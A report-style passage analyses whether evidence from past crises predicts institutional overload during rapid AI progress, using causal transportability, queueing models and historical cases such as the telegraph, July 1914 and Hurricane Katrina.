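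| Responders | Errors at ordinary load | Errors at doubled load | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| High capacity | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Past mix: 50% low, 50% high | 7.5% | 27.5% | 20 points |
| New mix: 20% low, 80% high | 6% | 20% | 14 points |

A historian who studied the past mix of responders would report that a surge raises errors by 20 points. If AI, or anything else, has since made 80 per cent of responders high-capacity, a surge now raises errors by 14 points. We calculate this by subtracting the formula's result for ordinary load from its result for doubled load. Under the fixed-responder assumption, we would use the old shares in the new setting and, in this example, overstate the effect of a surge by 6 points.

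The calculation only works if z is the characteristic that changes how people respond to the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect how anyone responds, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score will tend to be different ages and so respond differently. If the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and adjusting it for language skills introduces an error.

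Staff size is a stand-in for an agency's capacity. In the past, an agency with 200 analysts could probably read more reports than one with 50. With AI, the 50 might read more than the 200 used to, or they might spend most of the day checking what the software had written. A study that sorted agencies by staff size could therefore be accurate about the past but carry over poorly to agencies that use AI.

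### Responders unlike any in the record

The formula works only if the effect has been measured for every type of responder in the new setting. Suppose half of the responders are a type nobody has observed during a surge, such as ministries in which AI systems make most decisions. Of the other half, 20 per cent have low capacity and 80 per cent have high capacity, so their average effect is 14 points, and they contribute half of that, or 7 points, to the overall figure.

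For the unfamiliar half, we know only that a surge can't raise or lower the chance of an error by more than 100 percentage points, so this half contributes between −50 and +50 points. The overall effect therefore lies between −43 and +57 points, so we can't tell whether a surge would cause more errors or fewer.

We could narrow the range by observing the new ministries in ordinary times. If they made serious errors in 4 per cent of decisions, a surge could lower that rate by at most 4 points or raise it by at most 96, and the overall effect would lie between 5 and 55 points. We would then know that a surge raises the error rate overall, but the worst case would barely change. To learn much about the worst case, we would have to observe the ministries under heavy load.

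Assumptions can also narrow the range. If extra load never reduces errors, the overall effect is at least 7 points. If AI-run ministries also cope with a surge no worse than low-capacity people do, the effect is at most 22 points. A range of 7 to 22 would be useful to a planner, but the upper limit depends entirely on the second assumption. Anyone who worries that AI systems might fail suddenly under unfamiliar conditions has good reason to reject that assumption.

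### Two paths from AI to errors

AI would change responders' capacity as well as the load on them, whereas the treatment in Los Angeles did not change anybody's age. This difference causes a separate problem for the formula, even if every type of responder is familiar.

Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the medical version, in which a drug affects a disease partly by changing a biological marker such as cholesterol. The results should be weighted by the cholesterol levels patients would have if they took the drug, rather than the levels they would have without it, because the drug changes those levels. In the formula, P*(z | do(x)) therefore replaces P*(z). The effects within each cholesterol group must also hold in the new population.

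In the causal diagram for an intelligence explosion, AI affects errors through two paths. One path goes through load, and the other goes through capacity, which AI could raise or lower.

By design, the best studies of past overload measure only the effects of the load itself. The Olympics were useful to researchers because they filled the evening news without changing the newsrooms. The results therefore contain no information about what happens when the cause of the overload also changes the newsroom.

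With both paths included, the formula becomes:

P*(y | do(a)) = Σl,c P(y | do(l), c) P*(l, c | do(a))

Here a is the level of AI, l is load and c is capacity. The first term on the right is the chance of an error at a given load and capacity, which past studies can help estimate. The second is the share of responders who would have each combination of load and capacity once AI reached level a, and no record of past crises contains this share. The formula also assumes that AI affects errors only through load and capacity, and that no unmeasured factor affects both errors and either load or capacity.

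In the invented example, the total effect of AI depends heavily on the second term. Before AI, with the 50/50 mix and ordinary load, responders make serious errors in 7.5 per cent of decisions. If AI doubles the load and raises the share of high-capacity responders to 80 per cent, errors rise to 20 per cent, a total effect of 12.5 percentage points. (The earlier figure of 14 points was the effect of the surge alone, among responders who had already improved.) If AI doubles the load but lowers the share of high-capacity responders to 20 per cent, errors rise to 35 per cent, a total effect of 27.5 points. A perfectly accurate study of load would be consistent with both results.

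Who gets the extra load also matters. Suppose AI doubles the load on half of the responders and leaves everyone's capacity unchanged. Average load and average capacity are the same whichever half gets the extra work, but errors rise from 7.5 to 12.5 per cent if it goes to the high-capacity half and to 22.5 per cent if it goes to the low-capacity half.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing term without an experiment. In the drug example, Pearl and Bareinboim show that it is enough to observe the marker in the new population among people who take the drug and people who don't, as long as nothing else influences both the marker and the decision to take the drug. The equivalent for AI would be to compare the load and capacity of agencies that use it with those of agencies that don't. The condition is hard to meet here because well-run agencies may adopt AI sooner, and they would have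 had high capacity anyway. A simple comparison would then make AI look more helpful than it is.

The first term could also change. It carries over only if responders with a given load and capacity make errors as often as they used to. They might make more if, for example, an AI adviser's wrong answers were so persuasive that even staff with plenty of time approved them. Pearl and Bareinboim draw an extra arrow wherever two settings may differ, and leaving an arrow out means claiming that this part works the same way in both. If every variable needed such an arrow, the settings would have no mechanism in common and no finding could carry over. Anyone who says we can learn nothing from history about an intelligence explosion is making the extreme claim that every variable needs an arrow, and should be ready to defend it for each one.

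### How much we need to know about the new setting

To decide where the two settings differ, we need to know something about the new one. This leads to what the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. We can apply a finding to a new setting only if we know that the two are similar in the ways that matter. But if we knew the new setting well enough to be sure of that, we could probably work out the answer directly, without the finding. This is a real danger for the two-path formula, because a researcher who had measured load and capacity throughout an intelligence explosion could have counted the errors as well.

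Steel replies that we can judge similarity with much less than full knowledge. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists can't experiment on people, so they want to know which animal is the better guide to humans. They know that in animals, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive substance, which damages DNA unless other enzymes make it harmless first. They can concentrate on the stages where the species are likely to differ, especially how well each makes the substance harmless. Mice are very good at this, while rats and humans are much worse, so the rat is the better guide.

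Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. A useful short cut is to compare a late stage of the process, where the effects of any earlier differences should show up. If the poison damages DNA about as much in human liver cells as in rat cells, the exact differences between the two species' enzymes matter less.

We can try the same method on disaster relief. AI is likely to change the early stages, in which reporters hear of disasters and editors choose which to cover, so the short cut is to look at the last stage, the officials' decisions. If officials who already receive AI summaries of every flood and storm still granted relief mainly to the disasters shown on television, the old finding would hold, and we would not need to know how the summaries worked.

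The shortcut fails if AI affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the stage we checked, so we have to look for such routes before relying on a late stage. Suppose a government let software release small payments whenever a flood reached a certain depth. Television coverage might influence officials as much as ever, but victims of floods that got no coverage would still receive some relief.

A more serious difficulty is that the ministries and newsrooms of an intelligence explosion don't exist yet, whereas toxicologists can study human liver cells today. The best substitutes are present-day institutions that already use AI, but applying what we learn from them to later ones is itself an extrapolation. The AI also keeps changing, so a study of how officials use one AI adviser may not hold for its successor, which could be more accurate, more persuasive or both. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's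 circle*, a discussion of Steel's book, argues that many difficulties in research on large language models are really questions about the limits of extrapolation.

Some findings need less of this guesswork than others. If voting rules cause most of the delay in American spending, we only have to check the public record to see whether the rules have changed. If leaders' limited attention causes it, we need to know how much of their work they have handed to AI and whether they act sooner as a result, which is much harder to observe.

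## Models of load and capacity when AI raises both

No record of past crises contains the combination of load and capacity that AI would produce, but we can work out what would follow from different guesses about that combination. The simplest model is a queue, in which problems arrive, wait and leave when someone has dealt with them.

### One office, one queue

Imagine an office that handles one problem at a time, in order of arrival. Problems arrive at random, 8 a month on average, and the office can resolve 10 a month on average. Most problems are fairly quick and a few are very slow (in the standard model, the times follow an exponential distribution). Nobody gives up waiting, and the staff work at the same pace however long the queue gets. If λ is the number of arrivals a month and μ is the capacity, then as long as μ is larger than λ:

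average time to resolution = 1 / (μ − λ)

A problem stays open for an average of 1/(10 − 8) months, or half a month. The work takes 3 days on average, and the problem spends the other 12 days waiting. About 4 problems are open at any moment, because 8 arrive each month and each stays open for an average of half a month.

Problems have to wait even when the office has spare capacity, because several sometimes arrive in the same week. The delay grows very quickly as the spare capacity runs out. A historian who watched the load rise from 5 problems a month to 8 would have seen the average delay rise from 6 days to 15. A further increase half as large, to 9.5 problems a month, would raise it to 60 days. Delays in past crises can therefore be a poor guide to delays under heavier loads, even if the responders stay exactly the same.

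If AI multiplies both load and capacity by ten, to 80 problems a month and capacity for 100, the average time to resolution falls to a twentieth of a month, or a day and a half. The office still has about 4 problems open at a time, so it looks as busy as before. If deadlines also come ten times sooner, a day and a half is as good as 15 days was before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this kind of even speed-up, which would leave history unchanged.

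If capacity rises only fivefold, to 50 a month, the backlog grows by 30 problems a month, and after a year the office would be 360 problems behind. The formula no longer applies because the delay never settles at an average.

### The human share

Capacity might stop at five times its old level because AI can't speed up every part of the work. Let s be the human share, the part of the time that only people can supply, and suppose AI does everything else k times faster. Then:

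total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

In the original office, a problem takes 3 days of round-the-clock work, or 72 hours. If the human share is 20 per cent, people need 14.4 of those hours. If AI does the other 57.6 hours ten times faster, it needs 5.8 hours, and the whole problem takes about 20. The total speed-up is about 3.6, although k is 10. Even if the AI's part took no time, the 14.4 human hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5. Computer scientists call this result Amdahl's law.

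With ten times the old load, a new problem arrives every nine hours on average, which is 12.5 per cent of 72 hours. If people need more than nine hours for each problem, the backlog grows without end, however fast the AI is. The table shows how the office would do with AI of different speeds.

| AI speeds up its part by | Capacity per month if the human share is 20% | Human share must be below this to sustain 80 problems a month |
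|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 28 | Impossible |
| 10 times | 36 | 2.8% |
| 20 times | 42 | 7.9% |
| 100 times | 48 | 11.6% |
| Without limit | 50 | 12.5% |

Speeding up the AI from 10 times to 100 times as fast would add only 12 problems a month to the office's capacity. Cutting the human share from 20 to 10 per cent would add 17, even with the slower AI. An office just inside the limit, with a human share of 12 per cent and instant AI, would still have a backlog, with an average of 24 problems open and 9 days needed to resolve each.

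The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If the AI instead prepares the next case while people decide the current one, capacity is 50 rather than 36 for a human share of 20 per cent and AI that is ten times faster. The 12.5 per cent limit doesn't change, because people still need the same number of hours per problem.

We don't know how large the human share is in real government work, and AI could change it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a future policy analyst made up of several AI agents. One reviews licensing rules, another checks case law and a third contacts outsiders for data. A human administrator then only has to approve or reject the result, which could take a minute or a week. If it took a minute, the human share would be tiny, but the approval would mean very little.

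Bullock and colleagues also cite a trial of software that looked for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the findings. Faster detection would only have given the department more findings that it was slow to act on.

Institutional schedules and human thought affect a queue differently, though MacAskill and Moorhouse treat them together as limits on good decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration's 15 days' notice of a committee meeting delays each decision without taking up anyone's working time, and the agency can advertise ten meetings at once. If the tenfold office above had to give 15 days' notice, each decision would take 16.5 days instead of 1.5, but the office would still keep up with its load. Fixed notice periods are therefore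 most harmful when a decision is urgent. They are also easier to remove than thinking time, because a government can change its own rules.

### More teams, delegation and triage

A government can try to get round the limit by adding teams. Three teams, each with capacity for about 36 problems a month, could together handle 107, which is more than enough for a load of 80. But if the problems affect one another, the teams have to consult. Suppose each team spends 5 per cent of its time consulting each of the others. Three teams would lose a tenth of their time and could still handle 96 problems. Ten teams would lose almost half, an eleventh would add nothing, and a twelfth would reduce the total. Adding teams also doesn't help with decisions that only one person, such as a president, can make.

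Delegation removes people from some decisions altogether. With instant AI and a human share of 20 per cent, the office can handle 50 problems a month, so AI would have to settle the other 30 alone. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall argues for some delegation, because AI's advantages of speed and scale disappear if a human has to approve every decision. He would keep human oversight for choices such as whether to release a powerful new model, and relax it elsewhere.

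The risk of delegation depends on which problems the office hands over. Bullock and colleagues discuss an older framework for government AI that allows full autonomy only where decisions are clear, repeatable and fairly simple. These decisions may already take people the least time. If the 30 delegated problems needed only 5 human hours each and the remaining 50 needed 20 each, the office would be short of staff again, because the remaining problems would take 1,000 hours and a 30-day month has 720.

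The office could instead turn problems away. To stay within its capacity of 50, it would have to refuse at least 30 a month, and someone would have to choose which. If people spent two hours sorting each of the 80 problems, they would use 160 hours, have time left to resolve only 39, and have to refuse 41. AI could do the sorting, but its mistakes would be hard to discover if nobody looked at the problems it rejected.

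Courts may face this choice early. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which studies people who represent themselves in American federal courts, warns that AI could increase litigants' ability to draft filings faster than it increases courts' ability to process them. Procurement rules and ethical standards may slow courts' use of AI. One suggested response is triage, but refusing to examine a claim properly is serious, because some of the new litigants will have good cases they could not have brought without AI.

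### Clusters, and help that comes too late

The original office received its problems one at a time. If the same 8 problems a month arrived in groups of b, the average time to resolution would be (b + 1)/2 times as long. In groups of four, it would rise from 15 days to about 37, with the same average load and staff.

This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI would be the common cause of many of the problems. A single new model might make several kinds of fraud and cyberattack possible in the same week. If the load grew tenfold because each event brought ten problems instead of one, a tenfold rise in capacity would not stop the backlog from growing. Problems would take about 8 days to resolve on average, compared with a day and a half if they arrived one at a time, and 22 would be open instead of 4.

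It also matters whether load or capacity rises first. Suppose the load rises tenfold in January, but the AI that raises the office's capacity tenfold doesn't arrive until July. By then about 420 problems are waiting. The office can now resolve 20 more a month than it receives, so it needs another 21 months to catch up. If the AI had arrived before the load rose, there would have been no backlog.

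MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about what people can leave to later AI depends on this order. They consider a sceptic who thinks the only problem that needs work now is making sure superintelligent AI does what people want. The sceptic reasons that if this fails, no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, the AI can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to later AI. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

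But they think other problems will arrive before the AI that could help solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and could then control the more capable AI that came later. In the queue model, a problem resolved late still counts as resolved, so the model understates the harm in cases like this.

Some opportunities also close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They argue that two rival countries might agree to share power before either knows which will develop superintelligence first, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. The winner would have no reason to offer that deal afterwards. Officials serve for years and take years to train,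 so those in office at the start may have to manage with what they already know.

They also suggest postponing some problems until help is available. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they have had time to consider it with superintelligent advice. In the queue model, postponement keeps the load down until capacity has risen.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that institutions will remain a firm limit. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could well remove notice periods, but it would not by itself help officials understand what they were approving. People could reduce the human share to zero by letting AI decide everything,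 but MacAskill and Moorhouse count a gradual, voluntary handover of this kind among the dangers. The limit they describe therefore depends partly on human brains and partly on how much control people choose to keep.

### Whether the load will rise that fast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the load to rise much more slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did, because its effects come through use, and people have to learn new habits, reorganise their work and change laws to use it well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century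 technology, although the problems this causes are obvious.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the difference between having a tool and relying on it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites figures from an August 2024 survey showing that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also often find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, an example of Amdahl's law in an ordinary company.

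The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users set the pace. It thinks the users who matter are AI companies, the military, and politicians and their staff, and that AI companies in particular are skilled and face little regulation. It cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and another in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures combine important and trivial uses. In the American Medical Association survey they cite, only about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year. The two surveys of doctors probably asked different questions, and neither measured how much AI changed the doctors' decisions.

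Later evidence is also inconclusive. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and called the speed unprecedented, though the company sells AI and has an interest in the claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats the figures as ambiguous. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but without a visible effect on the whole economy. This could mean that organisations are slow to make real use of it, or that they are still reorganising and the gains will come later.

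Forecasting overload requires knowing how fast AI spreads both among those who cause problems and among those who deal with them, because the two speeds may differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use in hospitals. Criminals can use AI to write malicious software before hospitals have retrained their staff, and a hospital's slow adoption of AI would not protect it from an attack.

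Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for problems that depend on millions of people changing how they work, such as mass unemployment, and weaker for problems that a few people can cause. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which is the case this report considers. If they are right, there would hardly be an intelligence explosion, and studies of past crises should apply fairly well because neither the load nor the responders would change much within a few years.

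### Agencies that break down or rebuild

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to both add to governments' work and disrupt them from within. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), he predicts that even a well-managed intelligence explosion would probably bring down some states or change their form of government. He thinks agencies will need "firmware-level" reforms to their hiring, procurement, procedures and structure, and that Congress will have to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. He also warns that extra layers of oversight on the government's own use of AI make systemic failure more likely.

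He argues that the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation all led to changes of regime. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said that we should by default expect the next technological transition to bring institutional changes of similar size. These comparisons are loose. Hall, for instance, thinks the upheavals that followed the printing press took about two centuries to work through. The comparisons show that institutions can change a great deal, but they are little evidence of how an agency would perform during a few years of rapid change, which we would need to know to forecast overload.

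His point about reform is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an office that can handle 10 problems a month reorganises for six months, during which it can handle only 7 a month, and afterwards it can handle 20. If it reorganises at its usual load of 8 a month, it falls behind by 6 problems and then catches up in half a month. If it waits until the load has doubled to 16, it falls behind by 54 and then needs more than a year to catch up. Without reform, it would never catch up with the doubled load. In this example the reform is worth making either way, but delaying it means a year of poor service, which the office might not survive politically.

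The Bullock paper, which Hammond co-wrote, describes how the rebuilt agencies might use AI that can do practically all of an official's work and could adjust regulations continuously as circumstances change. It also predicts that AI will add to the load, as billions of AI agents act for their users and some help people hide their activities from the state. The paper recommends combining AI with human judgement, because people might stop trusting a government whose decisions they could not examine.

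In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object that this misunderstands what bureaucracies do. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme, had to choose between stimulating the economy and immediately helping the unemployed. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An AI system could calculate the effects of each option, but there is no correct way to weigh such goals against each other, so someone has to make a political choice. Farrell and Shalizi argue that officials at every level make such choices, not only those at the top.

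If so, the human share can't fall as far as the Bullock paper suggests without taking political choices away from people. Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to manipulate the AI that reports on them. Chinese provincial officials have long distorted the economic statistics that their superiors used to judge them, and they could order subordinates to write flattering documents for the AI to read. Leaders who relied on the AI's summaries would then have to spend time checking them.

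A defender of Hammond could answer that agencies spend much of their time on work that involves no such conflict. The US government's inventory of its AI projects listed more than 1,000, including translation, data entry and crop yield forecasts. Faster translation would leave officials more time for hard choices. How much more depends on how they now divide their hours between such work and hard choices, and neither side offers a measurement of that.

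### AI on the side of institutions

Hall is the most hopeful writer discussed here. He compares AI to the printing press, which made information easy to get, and thinks AI could do the same for analysis. Governments could notice problems sooner and deliver services faster. Citizens could each have an AI delegate that followed council meetings, alerted them to decisions that affected them and tracked what their representatives did between elections. Members of Congress seem to side more with their donors when a disaster distracts the public. A delegate that kept monitoring them during a disaster might make this harder, if its user still read the warnings.

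Hall's own experiments are a reason for caution. He asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing of substance. More AI labour doesn't necessarily raise capacity, because agents can fill one another's time with procedure. In another experiment, AI reproduced professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its advice. A lobbyist who learned which changes worked could use them on every AI delegate running on the same model.

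*Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* raises a different objection, that AI could make the executive faster without helping the courts and legislators who are supposed to check it. New leaders find it hard to impose their will on a large civil service, but they could easily change the instructions of an AI system that did the civil servants' work. Hall largely shares this worry. He considers control over AI the hardest part of the problem and proposes that companies give outside bodies the power to halt their plans, if necessary on condition that competitors do the same. He admits that companies are not yet under enough pressure to agree.

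Some of the tools Hall recommends would also increase the load. He wants AI delegates to submit paperwork, comment on proposed regulations and claim benefits that people never got round to claiming. This would help claimants but give agencies more work. If delegates tripled the number of claims at an office like the one above, from 8 a month to 24, and people still had to do half the work on each claim, even instant AI could only double the office's capacity, from 10 to 20. The backlog would grow by 4 claims a month until the office hired more people or let the AI decide more of the claims.

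## Past cases in which a technology or disaster changed the responders

We could choose any capacity in the queue models, but it would be better to know how capacity changed in real cases. History can help because AI is not the first driver to change the responders as well as the load. The electric telegraph changed how diplomats worked, computers took over much of the trading in shares, and some disasters have put police officers and hospitals out of action when people needed them most.

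### The telegraph in the embassy

*Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003) examines how the telegraph changed diplomacy in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The telegraph cut the time it took to send messages between governments from weeks or months to less than a day. Steury (2004), in a review of the same title, describes the effect on embassy staff, who were not used to sustained work. They had to encode and encipher everything they sent, and decipher, decode and copy out a much larger volume of incoming messages. Their work had previously left time for other pursuits, but it became more than a full-time job.

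The telegraph delivered messages much sooner than ships did, but it gave embassies more work. Staff did not have to work on a letter during its weeks at sea, so faster delivery saved them no work, and telegrams also had to be coded. Suppose an embassy exchanged ten letters a week, at two hours of work each. If it then exchanged thirty telegrams a week, and coding raised the work to three hours each, its weekly load would rise from 20 hours to 90.

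Foreign ministries gained more than embassies did. They could send instructions more often and demand more reports, and they took over decisions that ambassadors had once made alone. But ministers no longer had days or weeks to think while they waited for an answer, and some later missed that time. Public opinion had usually formed after a crisis was over, but now it formed while ministers were still deciding. A forecaster in 1840 who assumed that diplomats would not change would have underestimated both how much a ministry could control and how hurried its ministers would be.

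The loss of independence was uneven. According to Publishers Weekly's 2003 review of *Under the Wire*, Nickles concludes that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy. Steury goes further and suggests that the new limits on ambassadors may have been more annoying than real, because most governments hesitated to ignore a senior envoy. Ambassadors could also still act without consulting their governments, even though the telegraph made it possible for governments to control them. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) recounts that in July 1914 the French ambassador to Russia, Maurice Paléologue, supported Russia's plans to defend Serbia without waiting for Paris to confirm. This was nearly fifty years after a lasting telegraph cable first crossed the Atlantic, and Paléologue could have asked Paris and had an answer quickly.

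Cost also slowed adoption. In November 1866 the American secretary of state, William Seward, sent his first enciphered telegram across the Atlantic, which cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Prices had fallen a great deal by 1914, but Steury reports that on 13 July of that year an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, still sent his warnings of war to Washington by letter. The letter arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Like the civil servants who could not easily use the best AI models in 2025, he could not easily use a faster tool that already existed.

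The telegraph also made diplomats easier to spy on. Most telegrams crossed other countries on commercially owned cables, and governments routinely kept copies of those sent from their territory. In 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico the return of its lost territories if it joined Germany in the war. His telegram travelled over British-controlled cables, and British naval intelligence deciphered it and passed it to the United States. About a month after the news broke, the United States declared war on Germany. A ministry that sent all its deliberations through one company's AI would be taking a comparable risk.

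### The War of 1812 and the *Trent* affair

Nickles uses two Anglo-American crises to examine what faster messages might have changed. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend its restrictions on American trade, one of the main American grievances. Two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic, the United States declared war. The Americans kept fighting after the news arrived, partly because the British navy was still forcing sailors from American ships into its service, so a telegraph cable might not have prevented the war.

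Slow messages may have helped calm the *Trent* affair. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a United States warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and took off two Confederate envoys. The news reached London on 27 November. The British government's demand for the envoys' release reached Washington on 18 December, and Lincoln's cabinet agreed to it on 26 December. Both countries had telegraph lines on land, so the news and the public's anger spread fast at home, but no working cable crossed the Atlantic. Each government therefore had weeks to calm down before it had to answer the other.

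London could have used a cable to send its demand while the American public was still celebrating the seizure, and a refusal could have come back within a day or two. That might have led to war, but Lincoln was already fighting one and had strong reasons to avoid another, so he might have released the envoys anyway. The two crises suggest that the effect of faster messages depends on what the messages contain. The delay in 1812 held up a concession, while the delay in 1861 held up a threat and gave the government that received it time to reconsider. A forecaster who knew only that messages would travel faster could not have said whether war would become more likely.

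### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the best-known case of leaders making decisions while telegrams poured in. Žukas cites Nickles's view that the volume of messages reaching ministries hindered decisions and added to confusion and anxiety. On 27 July, Paléologue wrote in his diary that he was overwhelmed by telegrams and calls and that his head was spinning.

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, tried to measure this kind of pressure. His coders read published diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, and recorded how often decision-makers treated time as an important factor. The coders largely agreed with one another (reliability was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Holsti expected that as stress rose, leaders would pay more attention to time and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also looked at how leaders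 saw their own alternatives and those of their allies and enemies, and at the flow of messages between them.

He divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal volumes of documents, so the early periods are much longer than the last ones. He then ranked the periods by how often time came up in the documents, and compared those up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August. He used the Mann–Whitney U test, which counts how often a period from one group outranks a period from the other. The count of early periods outranking late ones would be zero if every late period ranked above every early one. If there were seven early periods and five late ones, the chance of that happening in a random order would be 1 in 792.

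The documents broadly supported Holsti's hypotheses. Those that officials wrote only for their colleagues gave much the same results as the whole set, so leaders weren't just talking about urgency for the public's benefit. Holsti also found that during the final week, leaders increasingly believed their rivals could and would strike a sudden, crippling blow, although no state in 1914 was able to do so. Leaders were therefore partly mistaken about how much time they had.

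Still, the study is weak evidence about the telegraph. Every government in it had the telegraph, so the study can't compare this crisis with a similar one conducted by letter. The test treats the twelve periods as separate observations, but they all come from one crisis that kept getting worse, and almost anything that rose over the summer would pass. Holsti also acknowledged that one of his hypotheses needed a numerical definition of overload, but after discussing the problem he did not settle on one. We therefore know that leaders felt more hurried, but not at what point messages arrived faster than they could be read.

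Much of the hurry came from military plans. A Russian general, Dobrorolski, explained that once the moment for mobilisation was chosen, there was no going back. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the chief of staff that he could now "smash the telephone" and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the tsar could not change his mind again. Faster messages had also made it easier for two officials of the same government to give an ally opposite advice. In Berlin, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, while the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, wired Vienna to stand firm and mobilise.

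The telegrams between Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II are the clearest test of whether fast communication could slow the crisis. On 29 July the tsar signed an order to mobilise all his forces. Žukas relates that when a telegram from the Kaiser arrived that evening, the tsar withdrew the order within twenty minutes and allowed mobilisation only against Austria-Hungary. The next day Sazonov persuaded him to order general mobilisation, so the telegram had delayed it by about a day. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, notes that the two monarchs' telegrams of 31 July crossed and that neither offered a concession. When messages cross, each side is answering the other's earlier position, and this can happen at any speed if both sides write before reading the other's latest message.

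Historians disagree about what the monarchs meant by these telegrams, but most now doubt that they could have prevented the war. According to Žukas's review of the debate, Christopher Clark thinks they could delay decisions without altering either country's strategy, and notes that both foreign offices vetted the exchange. Gerd Krumeich sees the Kaiser's first telegram as a genuine turn towards restraint, while Gordon Martel thinks Bethmann Hollweg wanted it mainly to make Russia look like the aggressor. Some recent histories barely mention the correspondence.

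Steury says that speed "certainly was not the issue" in July 1914. Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum, and five more to declare war. That delay is a good argument against blaming the telegraph for the whole crisis, though it doesn't rule out overload in the final week, when the hardest decisions came. Even in that week, some important failures had nothing to do with a lack of time. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply and decided there was no longer any reason for war. Bethmann Hollweg did not pass the Kaiser's full message on to Vienna, which declared war that day. As with Hungary in 1956, leaders' earlier decisions probably mattered more than their workload.

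### When the disaster disables the responders

The telegraph gave diplomats more work but left them able to do it, whereas some disasters disable the responders themselves. In *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli argued that such events differ in kind from ordinary disasters and that planners should call them catastrophes. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans and the Mississippi coast five years later, and Quarantelli applied the distinction to it in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

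In a disaster, most of the town still works. Even the major 1985 earthquake in Mexico City destroyed less than 2 per cent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes could stay with relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so few people had anywhere nearby to go. Katrina flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans, including the buildings many emergency organisations worked from. Early reports suggested that only about two-thirds of the city's police officers turned up for duty and stayed on. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed practically all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns.

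A disaster that disables local responders can also cut off help from neighbours. After Hurricane Katrina, small towns in southern Mississippi would normally have looked to New Orleans, the nearest big city, but it was under water. Suppose a city has 90 rescue crews and received another 60 from nearby towns in past disasters, so a planner counts on 150. If a catastrophe puts a third of the city's crews out of action and also prevents the nearby towns from sending any, 60 crews are left. If there are also three times as many calls as in past disasters, each crew faces seven and a half times as many as before. A planner who had studied only smaller disasters might have foreseen the increase in calls but not the loss of crews.

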